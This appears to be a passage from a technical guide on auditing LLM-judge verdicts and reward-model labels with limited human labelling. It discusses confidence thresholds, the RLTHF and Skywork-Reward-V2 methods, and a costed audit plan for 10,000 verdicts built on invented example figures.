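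Jung and colleagues also tested a distribution shift by setting the threshold on answers from some models and applying it to answers from others. The system still reached its target in more than 90% of runs, and it judged only slightly fewer pairs automatically. The failures on HH-RLHF are more worrying because they occurred without a shift, on random splits of one dataset. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence scores that don't reliably rise with human agreement. They trained a small network to produce better scores, using about 3,000 more examples per dataset, but this raised the success rates on HH-RLHF only to 51.6% and 42.8%. A developer should therefore test the confidence score on their own data before relying on it.

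Abstaining can also distort comparisons between models. Dorner and colleagues point out that if a judge abstains more often on good answers than on bad ones, or the reverse, an average over the remaining answers is biased. The developer has to include the human labels for the cases where the judge abstained in the average.

### Using selected labels to train a reward model

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use people to correct a training set. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label, keep the labels it agrees with most, and reverse those it contradicts most strongly. People label the pairs next to the reversed ones, where the reward model still tends to contradict GPT-4o but less clearly. The researchers then train a new reward model on the human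 labels and the most trusted GPT-4o labels, and repeat the process.

With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On the Reddit summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. These gains depended on which pairs humans labeled, since the same number of labels on random pairs helped only slightly. They also depended on repeating the human labels in the training data and leaving out doubtful GPT-4o labels. In an ablation on HH-RLHF, the full method reached 87.7% after five rounds, but only 75.8% without those two steps.

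An accuracy of 89.6% is surprisingly high for this dataset. The reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF had an AUC of 0.789, which suggests much lower accuracy, so the two studies may have used different pairs or labels. The method also did worse on an eighth of the data than on a quarter, so 6% may not be enough for a small dataset.

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used human labels to guide other models' labelling instead of using them on the hardest pairs. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on human-labelled pairs. For every pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for the other models to label. One human decision can therefore influence many labels, even when that decision is wrong.

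In the next stage, Liu and colleagues kept existing labels without further checks if the reward model was confident they were right. RLTHF makes a similar assumption about the labels it trusts most, although people check a small sample of them, less than 0.1% of the data. If a judge and a reward model share a bias towards long answers, both can be confident about the same wrong label, and neither method would send it to a person.

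### An audit plan for 10,000 verdicts

Suppose a judge has decided whether each of 10,000 answers meets a criterion, and it is confident about 7,000 of its verdicts. The developer draws 300 verdicts at random from the confident group and 300 from the rest. People label those 600 answers without seeing what the judge decided. The table gives invented results:

| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
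| All verdicts | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 50% |
| Answers labelled by people | 300 | 300 |
| Judge passed, people failed | 5 | 60 |
| Judge failed, people passed | 1 | 30 |
| Corrected pass rate | 78.7% | 40% |

Prediction-powered inference gives the corrected rate for each group. In the confident group, the judge passed four more answers than people did, or 1.3% of 300, so the group's pass rate falls from 80% to 78.7%. Weighting the groups by size gives an overall pass rate of 67%, with a margin of error of about ±2 points, compared with the judge's 71%. Without the judge, the same precision would take more than 1,500 random labels. The judge is right about 90% of the time and only 67% of the answers are good, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold and the saving can exceed a factor of two.

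The developer should decide beforehand how many errors in the confident group are acceptable. If at most 8 of the 300 sampled verdicts are wrong, the error rate in the whole group is below 5% with 95% confidence. The table shows six errors, which meets this standard. A group with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time. If the group fails, the developer can raise the confidence threshold and draw a new sample, or send more cases to people. Spending all 600 labels on uncertain verdicts would find more errors but leave the confident 70% of the data unchecked.

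What happens next depends on how the developer will use the verdicts. The audit is enough to report a pass rate. If the verdicts will serve as training labels, about 900 of the uncertain ones are wrong, and people may need to label the whole group. The table compares the options at $16 a label, the value that Yang and colleagues put on a lawyer's judgment in *JudgmentBench*:

| Plan | Human labels | Cost of labels | Wrong verdicts left |
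|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | $0 | about 1,040 |
| Audit only | 600 | $9,600 | about 940 |
| Audit, then label every uncertain case | 3,300 | $52,800 | about 130 |
| Label everything | 10,000 | $160,000 | 0 |

Judge calls at one cent each would add $100. Labelling the rest of the uncertain group costs $43,200 and removes about 810 errors, or $53 per error. Labelling the remaining confident verdicts costs $107,200 and removes about 130, or $800 per error. If a wrong verdict costs the developer $200, the third plan is the cheapest, and it uses 67% fewer labels than the fourth. If a wrong verdict costs $20, the audit alone is cheaper than also labelling the rest of the uncertain group.

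The zero in the last row assumes that the human label is always right. A second person should independently label perhaps 100 of the audited answers to show how often people disagree. The sample is also too small to find rare faults. If one confident verdict in 1,000 approves dangerous advice, there is a 74% chance that the 300 labelled verdicts include none of them. Finding such verdicts requires a targeted search, such as having people read every approved answer that recommends a dose.

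The results apply only to the policy, prompts and judge that produced these verdicts. If any of them changes, the developer needs a new random sample that includes confident verdicts. The developer can then use the old labels to revise the rubric, but must not use the new ones for this until the audit is finished. Otherwise the developer would be testing the rubric on the examples used to improve it.
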